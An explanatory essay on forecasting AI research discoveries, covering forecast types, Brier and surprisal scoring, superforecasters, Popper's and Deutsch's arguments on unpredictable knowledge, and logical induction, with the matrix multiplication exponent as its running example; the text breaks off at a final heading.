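# Forecasting what AI research will discover

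## What can be forecast about a discovery and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting AI research means predicting what research on AI systems, or research by them, will find. For research on AI systems, the open question is what the next systems will be able to do. As of late 2026, AI systems also prove theorems and find algorithms of their own, so for research by AI systems the question is which ones they will prove or find. The two kinds of research overlap a good deal, because when an AI system finds a faster algorithm, its makers also learn of a capability they may not have expected.

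How much people can forecast about a discovery matters for safety policy because anyone writing a rule in advance has to specify what it applies to. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to add a particular protection or stop work if a model reaches a particular capability, which is possible only if someone can describe that capability before it exists. If people can foresee test scores but not new ideas, they can write rules about test scores but will have to prepare for new ideas in some other way.

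### Four kinds of forecast

A level forecast is a prediction of a measured quantity's value at a given date, such as an AI system's score on a benchmark, or standard test. A date forecast is an estimate of when a named result will arrive. A direction forecast is a prediction of whether the answer to an open question will be true or false. A content forecast is a description of the new idea, method or finding itself.

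Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, shows how differently these behave. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that any method could reach or come arbitrarily close to. It cannot be less than 2, since the answer alone has n² entries. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion steps with an exponent of 3, about 270 million with 2.81, and one million with 2.

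The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is fixed, but the best proven upper bound on it changes over time and can be forecast. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, traces the bound from 2.81 in 1969 to about 2.371 by 2024, an average fall of 0.008 a year. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 2.355 for 2026. OpenAI reported a bound below 2.258 in late September 2026, and the reported bound fell to 2.25 on 2 October, about thirteen years earlier than the trend would have predicted.

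The matching date forecast would have given a year for someone to determine ω exactly. That took until 24 November 2026, more than fifty-five years after Strassen, when OpenAI released a 111-page manuscript proving that ω is 9/4. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof-auditing site Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), rebuilt the Lean code and ran it through two separate checking programs.

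On direction, the question was whether ω equals 2. Many researchers expected that it did, and they were wrong. A direction forecast asks little of the forecaster: a sceptic who bet against 2 would have won without any notion of 9/4. (Direction can go either way, of course. In the same autumn AI-assisted work proved the Riemann hypothesis and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.)

A content forecast would have had to describe the argument, which in Maier's account runs roughly as follows. Suppose an algorithm beat 9/4 by some fixed margin. One could then use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. But a separate theorem sets a lower bound on the resources such networks need, and repeated shrinking would go below that bound, so no such algorithm exists. Anyone who had written this down in 2025, in enough detail for others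 to check, would have had most of the proof. This is the intuition behind the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

The content of a discovery is easier to forecast once its central idea is public. OpenAI's October argument for the upper limit showed that fast methods exist but didn't give one explicitly. It would have been easy to predict that someone would, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) did so within four weeks.

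### Probabilities, calibration and base rates

Forecasters can rarely be sure that a result will arrive in a given year, and vague language doesn't show how likely they think it is. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. Forecasters therefore give a probability for a yes-or-no question and usually a range, called a confidence interval, for a level or a date. An 80% confidence interval is one that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value, normally with a 10% chance that the value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above.

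Numerical probabilities matter most when words are too imprecise to settle a decision. For example, a precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 5%. "Unlikely" could mean 2% or 10%, and the precaution is worth its cost only at 10%.

Checking a probability takes many forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur, and about 80% of their 80% intervals contain the true value. In an early check of calibration, the meteorologist Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained about 7% of the time when forecasters had given rain less than a 20% chance, and only half the time when they had given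 it 80% or more. The forecasters were badly overconfident about rain, but their forecasts were still informative because rain was more common when they gave it a higher probability. A user could have corrected for the bias by reading "90%" as "50%".

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. Brier's paper also has a run of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would have done best to say 30% every time. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which day to carry an umbrella. That 30% is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. It is the figure to start from, and forecasters show skill by going above it on days when rain is more likely and below it on days when rain is less likely.

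Base rates are much harder to find for discoveries than for rain, because there are hundreds of rainy days to count, but researchers can settle the exponent of matrix multiplication only once. The forecaster has to choose a class of similar events, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice. For example, famous open problems in mathematics were solved at a very different rate over the twentieth century than problems that an AI company had its systems working on in 2026.

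### The Brier score and surprise in bits

Comparing forecasters requires a single score for each forecast, and the most common is the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives its modern form as (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

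Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gave a 10% chance that somebody would settle ω within the year. Somebody did, so the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If nobody had, the score would have been (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", so it runs from 0 to 2, and the same forecast scores 1.62. Readers comparing old papers with new ones have to halve the old figures.

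Squaring the gap makes honest reporting the best strategy. A forecaster who believes the chance is q and reports p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q, so reporting q gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Many natural-looking rules lack it. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability placed on the right answer. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% averages 0.72 points under this rule, while one who answers 5% averages 0.80.

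The second part, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so it remains even when the forecaster is honest. For a true 10% chance it is 0.09, the average of many scores of 0.01 and an occasional 0.81.

The other common measure is surprise in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit of surprise. An event given a 10% probability carries 3.3 bits, slightly more than three heads in a row. Surprise is another name for the logarithmic score (the Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules* lists "surprisal" as a synonym), which is also proper. The two measures differ most for events that the forecaster had nearly ruled out.

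| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 |

If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 1%, but its surprise, measured in bits, is 50% higher. A forecast of zero would make the surprise infinite, which is why Metaculus doesn't allow forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Surprise is the more informative measure for discoveries, because the events that matter are often ones that most people had dismissed.

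Bits also add up, so a surprise can be split among the parts of a forecast. Suppose the forecaster who gave ω a 10% chance of being settled in 2026 also thought that, if settled, it was 80% likely to equal 2. If ω was settled that year and did not equal 2, the forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is 5.6 bits of surprise. The date accounts for 3.3 of those bits and the value for 2.3, so the forecaster was more wrong about the date than about the value.

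### Superforecasters

Some people score well year after year. The evidence comes mainly from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Five research teams competed to give the best probabilities on questions about topics such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Each year the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, put the top 2% of its forecasters into groups of twelve. It called them superforecasters, a word that now means anyone with a top record in such tournaments.

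According to Tetlock and colleagues, the superforecasters did not fall back toward the average in the second year, and their averaged forecasts beat the accuracy goals that IARPA had set for the fourth. Some experts whom the project consulted had predicted a decline, since people who reach the top 2% by chance should do worse the next year. Overconfidence among the project's forecasters was about as low as among weather forecasters, who get daily practice and quick feedback.

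That is good evidence of skill at a particular kind of question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the questions as mostly geopolitical, more than a month and less than a year ahead, and chosen so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Many discoveries meet none of these criteria. The last may matter most, because it excludes events that seem very unlikely.

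*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores from 2024 on ForecastBench, a standing set of questions about real events: 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.136 for the best language model working without access to crowd forecasts. The language model score is now out of date. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI agents on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. In a separate contest on Metaculus, ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

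### One surprise and a run of surprises

If even a whole season of questions cannot separate two good teams, a single question is very weak evidence that a forecaster is bad. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events, about two of them should happen, and the chance of at least one happening is 88%. A forecaster whose 10% events never happened should have given them lower probabilities.

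A single surprise is some evidence that a forecaster is poor. Suppose that events a good forecaster gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, while events a poor forecaster gives a 10% chance happen 30% of the time. If an observer starts out 10% sure that a forecaster is poor, and an event the forecaster gave a 10% chance happens, the observer should move to 25%. If the forecaster makes four such forecasts and all four events happen, the observer should be at 90%. The observer has to count every forecast, including those where the event didn't happen, because people tend to remember and repeat the misses, and leaving out the successes makes any forecaster's record look worse than it is.

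For forecasts of levels and dates, it also matters whether the misses are high or low. A forecaster whose intervals are too narrow will miss in both directions and should widen them, while one who keeps missing in the same direction has centred the intervals in the wrong place. If a forecaster is calibrated, each result has a 10% chance of falling above the 80% interval, so four in a row would have a probability of one in 10,000, or a surprisal of 13.3 bits.

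That figure assumes that the four questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. One good year for AI can raise every benchmark score at once. If all four scores rose entirely for the same reason, the forecaster has counted a single surprise of 3.3 bits four times. Metaculus handles this problem by changing the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments. Anyone judging a run of misses has to make a similar discount, though there is no exact method for doing so.

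*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises a real run of this kind, from an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Between 2021 and 2023, forecasters predicted AI scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Both AI experts and superforecasters gave forecasts that were too low, and the results fell in "the far right tail" of their ranges. The misses within one year may well have shared a cause, but a single fast year does not explain why the superforecasters were too low again in the second year, after seeing the first year's results. By then the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration. The second miss suggests that the superforecasters assumed too slow a rate of progress.

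## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

The superforecasters who guessed too low on AI benchmarks two years running could have corrected their error by guessing higher the next time. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that some errors about the future can't be corrected this way, because no rational method can predict what people will discover. His argument is good, but it applies to fewer forecasts than he thought. If it applied to every kind of forecast, better forecasters and more data would do little to help anyone plan around AI research.

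### Popper's five steps

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which a social scientist can predict its course. He called this belief historicism, and his best-known example was Karl Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from the book's preface, where it has five steps:

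1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a science, fails.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge influences history. McDonough's first example is antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen. The second is the economist Thomas Malthus's failed prediction, based on the science of his day, that a growing population would outrun its food supply and mass starvation would follow. More careful arithmetic wouldn't have helped Malthus, because he couldn't have known what people would later learn about farming, land management and birth control.

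Even if future knowledge cannot be predicted, some parts of history might still be predictable, because new knowledge can strongly influence history as a whole while having very little influence on some part of it. Popper accepted this, at least up to a point. In the same preface, he allowed that economists can predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains why Popper considered scientific predictions safe but historical prophecies unsafe. Most scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated from other systems and repeats itself, so they know that the necessary conditions hold and will continue to hold. Popper held that modern society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so nobody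 can make unconditional long-range predictions about it. The same is true of AI research, where each year's systems differ from the last and anyone's new idea can change what everybody else does.

Popper also separated trends from laws. A law holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and those conditions can change without warning. He didn't deny that trends exist or that they are useful in practice, but he objected to historicists treating them as laws. The best proven bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication illustrates the problem. It fell by about 0.008 a year for decades, then by more than a tenth within weeks in 2026.

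### Why nobody could know tomorrow's discoveries today

The argument depends on the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, which Popper supported in two ways. The simpler is a remark in the preface that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow." He found this convincing in itself, though he admitted it was not a logical proof.

The argument can be made into something close to a proof. Suppose someone had known in 2025 that mathematicians would learn in 2026 that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is 9/4. People can know only what is true, so the forecaster could have inferred immediately that ω is 9/4. The forecaster would then have known the result in 2025, and it would not have been a discovery of 2026. The same reasoning applies to any finding that someone can state exactly.

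The reasoning applies only to a forecaster who *knows* that the finding will come, not to one who thinks it 30% likely. The forecaster must also be able to say what the finding is. A person could have known in 2025 that mathematicians were about to settle whether ω equals 2, perhaps because a trusted colleague had said so, and still not have known the answer.

Popper meant his other support to be the logical proof. He published it in 1950 in a two-part paper on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics, and returned to it in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he argued against what he called scientific determinism, the doctrine that someone inside the world could in principle predict any future event as precisely as they liked. He concluded, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results. He extended this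 to whole societies, arguing that no society can scientifically predict what it will later know.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) divides the 1950 case into three arguments, two of which concern self-description. A machine that predicts everything about itself has to predict its own predicting, and for that it needs a full description of itself, including the part that does the describing. A diarist who had to record every event of the day, including the writing of each entry, would have the same problem. Each entry would be another event to record, so the diary would never be complete.

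The remaining argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer whether, at some later time, it would be able to determine whether all the information it held by then was consistent. He argued that the computer could not predict the answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that returns an error message when asked such a question. The error message is a physical event like any other, so the predictor can predict it. They find Popper's three arguments interesting but not fully convincing, and think Popper had doubts too.

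### A prediction that defeats itself

Rummens and Cuypers think that a simpler argument, which other philosophers developed in the 1960s and 1970s, does work. One machine has to predict whether another will choose 0 or 1, and print its prediction before the choice. The second machine reads the prediction and always chooses the opposite. If P is the prediction and A is the choice, then A = 1 − P. A correct prediction requires P = A, so P would have to equal 1 − P, which is true of neither 0 nor 1.

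A chooser like this would take a few lines of code and involve no randomness. More information doesn't help the predictor. Even if it can compute that it will print 0 and that the chooser will then pick 1, printing 1 instead would make the chooser pick 0. An observer who works out the same facts and doesn't tell the chooser will be right every time. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that a completely determined universe could be predictable from outside but not fully predictable from inside, because a prediction made inside the universe is one of the causes of what happens next. Izolda Takács goes further and argues that an all-knowing predictor cannot exist even in the abstract.

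The chooser can still defeat a predictor that gives a probability instead of a flat prediction. Suppose the chooser picks 1 whenever the printed probability of a 1 is below 50%, and picks 0 otherwise. The predictor then can't get a better Brier score than it would by answering 50% every time.

Researchers rarely defy a forecast out of spite, but forecasts do affect their work. McDonough makes this point about Marx, whose books warned capitalists about the weaknesses of capitalism and so gave them a chance to fix those weaknesses before the revolution. In research, a forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If a respected forecaster announces that a famous problem is close to a solution, more people may work on it and solve it sooner. A forecaster who understands how people are likely to react can allow for that. The paradox arises only when people would do the opposite of any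 possible forecast.

The claim that no predictor can predict everything is also much weaker than the claim that no predictor can predict discoveries. To establish the weaker claim, Rummens and Cuypers need only show that each predictor gets at least one event wrong, which leaves open how many others it gets right. A weather office can forecast rain even though it cannot foresee everything about its own future forecasts.

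Popper's conclusion about self-prediction is easier to defend when the results are discoveries. Suppose an AI system will print a proof on Friday, and its makers want to know on Monday what the proof will be. They could predict it correctly by running a copy of the system on faster computers and reading the output that afternoon, but only because the copy would already have found the proof. If there is no shorter way to work out what the system will print, predicting its research means doing the research early. Its makers could still predict, from its record on similar problems, that it will probably print *some* valid proof by Friday.

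### The wheel and the nuclear reactor

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave an informal version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. By the time the man has described the rim, hub and spokes, he has invented the wheel himself. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because making the prediction involves working out the concept.

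MacIntyre's argument is stronger than Popper's in one respect, because it applies to guesses as well as to knowledge. The man in the story has the idea as soon as he can say what he is guessing, even if he isn't sure of it. The argument is weaker in another respect, because it covers only radically new concepts, which many discoveries don't involve. For example, the number 9/4 was not a new concept in 2026, although parts of the proof may have been.

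MacIntyre wanted to show that social scientists and managers have less expert foresight than they claim. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces MacIntyre's long criticism of the human sciences to an anti-elitist humanism he took from the early British New Left. But MacIntyre thought social life was partly predictable, and *After Virtue* also lists things that make it so, including statistical regularities such as people catching more colds in winter.

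The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, took up Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions about the future from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can yet know. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to change while still accounting for the facts.

In an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch gives the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast how the world would produce its energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could be a source of power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy. Even if somebody had told the forecaster about nuclear power, Deutsch says, the forecaster might have wrongly concluded that the world would soon burn much less coal and oil, and that carbon dioxide would not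 build up in the air. Nobody in 1900 foresaw the environmental movement that turned many people against nuclear energy. This second failure is at least as worrying for anyone planning around future AI, because a planner could guess a coming capability correctly and still be badly wrong about what people will do with it.

Deutsch accepts that some forecasts are reasonable. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, provided that nobody acquires the knowledge and the wish to move the planet, and Deutsch thinks that prediction is reasonable because moving Mars would take an extreme change in human circumstances. The future of the Earth's atmosphere is harder to predict because people are already changing it. On this view, forecasts should be judged by how easily new knowledge could upset them. New knowledge could upset a forecast of AI capabilities far more easily than a forecast of Mars's orbit.

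Deutsch's most controversial claim, quoted in noah's notes on his ideas, *The Unknowable Future*, is that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will matter. Walker asked Deutsch whether people should set priorities using figures like the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. "Basically, absolutely not," Deutsch replied. He makes an exception when a good explanation supplies the number, as with the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth.

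Refusing to forecast discoveries doesn't solve a planner's problem, though. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson declared that physicists had already found all the more important fundamental laws. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few years. Michelson was also making a prediction about future knowledge, that there would be very little of it. A planner who covers only today's list of dangerous capabilities is likewise assuming that research will produce few new ones.

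### Objections and replies

Critics have disputed Popper's reasoning for decades. In the title of a 1978 paper, the philosopher Peter Urbach asked whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. One of the simplest objections, made in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, is that Popper's conclusion is true by definition. He defines future knowledge as what people will know later and don't know now, so it follows trivially that nobody has any of it now. It doesn't follow that there will be any, or that a given forecast about what people will come to accept must fail. Similarly, a professor could correctly tell a class that they cannot know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, without showing that the exam contains such questions.

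This objection succeeds against the claim to have *proved* that future knowledge is unpredictable, but it is weaker against the belief that much of it is. Mises Wire accepts that most past discoveries were unanticipated and that most future ones probably will be too. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) agrees with Popper that sociology and economics have no general theories that can predict large historical changes. A person can hold both views on the basis of the historical record alone.

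That position would have been awkward for Popper, who rejected induction (inferring general rules from past cases) and warned against treating trends as laws. Yet he seems to have expected one trend to continue, in which people keep making unexpected discoveries that change history. That expectation is a weak form of the historicism he was attacking. His best defence is to claim only that if there are new discoveries to come, nobody can say now what they are. A policymaker can reasonably accept the condition, since almost nobody expects AI research to stop making discoveries.

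Another objection is that somebody else may already know what will be discovered. A mathematics teacher can predict what a student will discover by the end of a lesson, and a company with an unreleased model can predict some of what the public will learn about AI next year. Popper's argument is consistent with both cases, because the forecaster already has the knowledge. The argument therefore applies only to knowledge that is new to everybody, which is why Popper had to extend it from single predictors to whole societies. An outsider's surprise is also poor evidence that a discovery was unforeseeable, since the outsider could sometimes have learned of it by asking someone who already knew.

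People can also foresee that a discovery will come without foreseeing what it is. Mises Wire mentions that at the start of the twentieth century some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. A defender of Popper can fairly answer that these people had only a vague notion of the product (pictures sent over a distance) and none of the science behind it. But this answer concedes that people can make useful predictions about a discovery, since a government could have started work on regulating broadcasting with only the vague notion.

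Mises Wire also points out that Popper and Marx could both have been right. Even if nobody can foresee all the important developments in history, somebody might still foresee one of them, such as the end of capitalism. A Popperian would naturally reply that some unforeseen discovery could upset any particular prediction, including that one. But a discovery could also upset the prediction of Mars's orbit, and Deutsch accepts that prediction. To treat the two cases differently, a Popperian has to say that a discovery is much more likely to upset one prediction than the other, which is already a rough judgement of probability.

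The most important way around the argument is to forecast in probabilities. Someone who gives a 30% chance that mathematicians will prove a conjecture by 2030 doesn't claim to know that the conjecture is true, so there is no contradiction. But nobody can prove a false conjecture, so the forecaster must also think the conjecture is at least 30% likely to be true.

Deutsch would say that a probability like 30% has no basis. The superforecasters' record counts against the strongest form of this view. Their probabilities were well calibrated, even though their questions were about events such as international clashes, which depend partly on what people learn and decide in the meantime. Deutsch could reply that the questions ran for less than a year, which leaves little time for new knowledge to affect the outcomes, and he might be right. Scoring forecasts of discoveries would show whether anyone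 can predict them as well.

Popper's followers disagree about how far to take his scepticism. The essay *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* argues against the writer Brett Hall, who, according to the essay, thinks it impossible to have expected results where human beings are concerned. The essay quotes Popper's advice on social reform, which was to compare "the results obtained with the results expected". I think the essay reads Popper better on this point, because he wanted governments to pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for unintended effects and correct their mistakes. He called this piecemeal social engineering, and a government can't do it without some idea of what each reform will achieve.

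### Which forecasts the argument excludes

The argument applies least to direction forecasts, which are predictions about whether the answer to an open question is true or false. Both possible answers can already be stated, so the forecaster doesn't have to invent a concept. Deutsch himself praises an example in the interview with Walker. When Jules Verne wrote *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, around 1870, nobody knew whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen sea. Verne argued that icebergs break off glaciers, that glaciers form on land, and that there are far more icebergs in the far south than in the far north, so there must be a southern continent. He was right, years before anyone went there to check. Direction forecasts can still be wrong, as the many researchers who expected ω to equal 2 found out.

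The argument also doesn't rule out forecasting the date of a result that someone has already named. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 and nobody proved it until 2026, and at any point in between a forecaster could have put a date on the proof without knowing how it would go. Nobody in 1850 could have put a date on nuclear power, because nobody had the concept. The need to have the concept first is a real limit for if-then commitments, which have to name the capability. Forecasters can still give a probability that at least one serious capability missing from today's list will appear by, say, 2028, and later check that forecast against the old list.

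Forecasters may be able to make a rough level forecast, such as an AI system's benchmark score next year, without knowing what its makers will invent to achieve it. Similarly, a club chess player facing the world champion can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. A player who could foresee the champion's moves would be as strong as the champion.

Unforeseen ideas still affect level forecasts, because they can speed up a trend or end it. Deutsch points out that in societies where knowledge hardly grew, people could predict that their great-great-grandchildren would suffer from the same diseases, and they were right until something destroyed the society. The distant future is much harder to predict in a society that keeps learning. If that is correct, how far ahead a forecast is useful depends on how much new knowledge arrives in the meantime, and faster research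 shortens that range. If AI systems made research five times as fast, a one-year forecast would be about as exposed to unforeseen ideas as a five-year forecast was before.

Popper and MacIntyre are largely right about content forecasts. Anyone who can completely describe a new idea already has it, and anyone who can completely describe a new proof, and check it, has the proof. But a forecast can be a partial description. Picking the right method from 1,000 known candidates takes about 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. Writing out a ten-page proof takes tens of thousands of bits, even at the common estimate of one bit per letter of English prose. Popper's argument doesn't rule out a forecaster picking the right method, which might be enough for some purposes, such as deciding which lines of research to watch.

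A forecast of a finding's content can even be exact when an existing theory already implies the finding. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory required. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, working separately, calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the difference, and astronomers at the Berlin observatory found Neptune there. Popper could fairly say that the new idea came from the calculation and that the observation only tested it.

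Mathematics is the extreme case, because existing theory already implies everything that anyone will ever prove from it. The axioms that mathematicians accepted in 1969 already implied that ω is 9/4, and the discovery was finding the derivation. Until then, mathematicians could be certain of the axioms but unsure of the theorem. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of every theorem.

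## Putting probabilities on unknown answers and unlisted possibilities

### Doubt about facts that are already fixed

Probability theory requires certainty about every theorem, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and a provable statement follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Anyone who follows the rules must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2 if it is true, and must give it zero probability if it is false. But the sensible probability for someone without a computer is 10%, which breaks the rules whether the claim is true or false.

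The usual defence of the rules of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is bound to lose money. With mathematical facts, this works only if the bookmaker knows the answer, because otherwise the bookmaker, like the bettor, doesn't know which side of the bet to take.

In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak asks what a person with limited computing time should believe about such facts. In a simplified version of his example, 30 of the 1,000 people at a party all know one another. A complete list of who knows whom determines whether guest 17 is one of the 30, but finding the group could take an enormous amount of computing. Someone short on time can start with a probability of 3%, lower it to zero if guest 17 knows fewer than 29 people, and raise it if guest 17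 knows unusually many.

They would do the same if their host had lied and no such group existed. Barak compares this to estimating the chance that a unicorn has blue eyes. Researchers were in that position for decades when they discussed which approach was most likely to bring the exponent of matrix multiplication down to 2, since no approach could.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and his co-authors, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaced the all-knowing bookmaker with many fast but limited ones. Their method, logical induction, works like a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if true and nothing if false, and the share's price is the statement's probability.

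A slow process adds to a public list of proven theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are computer programs that use all the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell. Their daily computing time grows with n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof is on the list, the trader makes 50 cents every day, and it has risked only what it spent before then. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices that no trader of this kind can exploit.

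Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, spending $5. Once "A or B" is proved, the shares must be worth at least $10 together, even though it will never be clear which ones pay. *Logical Induction* counts this as a gain. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would forecast whether statements are provable, and some are neither provable nor refutable.

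Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate such prices. Each day, their algorithm adds more traders from a list of all the eligible ones, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can make almost no money. These prices exist because every trader has to change its orders smoothly as prices change. If the large trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, it will do neither at some price in between, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to all the shares at once. If traders could change their orders abruptly, they could profit at any price on a sentence like "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today".

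In the long run, no fast program can keep profiting from a flaw in the prices. If a price kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price eventually settles. For a similar reason, the price of every theorem approaches $1. This last result would be easy to achieve on its own, by pricing everything at zero and moving each theorem to $1 when its proof appears.

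The more impressive result is about theorems whose proofs are still far off. If a program can quickly list theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the proofs get longer and longer and the nth one will not appear for another million days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest. Where there is no pattern, the prices approach the right frequency. If late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

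### What the market does not guarantee

None of these results establishes that the prices are any good on a particular day. Someone could replace the first billion days of prices with random numbers and the market would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited amount in a billion days.

Better engineering can't completely solve this problem. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement, a day by which its price would be above 99 cents if it were a theorem, and could do the same for 99.9 cents and so on. Unprovable statements settle at prices below $1, so their prices would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline, since one of the two would eventually turn up. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can do this.

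The guarantees are also weakest for the questions people most want to ask. They cover long lists of similar statements, and there was only one Riemann hypothesis. Its price had to approach $1 eventually, but nothing in the theorem makes 60% a better answer than 95% for 2020. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves describe the algorithm as "ultimately impractical". (For famous open questions, researchers have used rougher methods, such as Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, comparing the simplest possible world in which the answer is yes with the simplest in which it is no.)

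Forecasters can still apply the test by checking whether a simple betting rule would have made money against their past forecasts. A forecaster whose predictions of AI benchmark scores are too low year after year would lose money to a trader who always bets that the score will be higher than predicted. A rule that wins shows the forecaster what to fix, but passing the test on a short record is only weak evidence that the forecasts are good.

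### Expecting to be surprised

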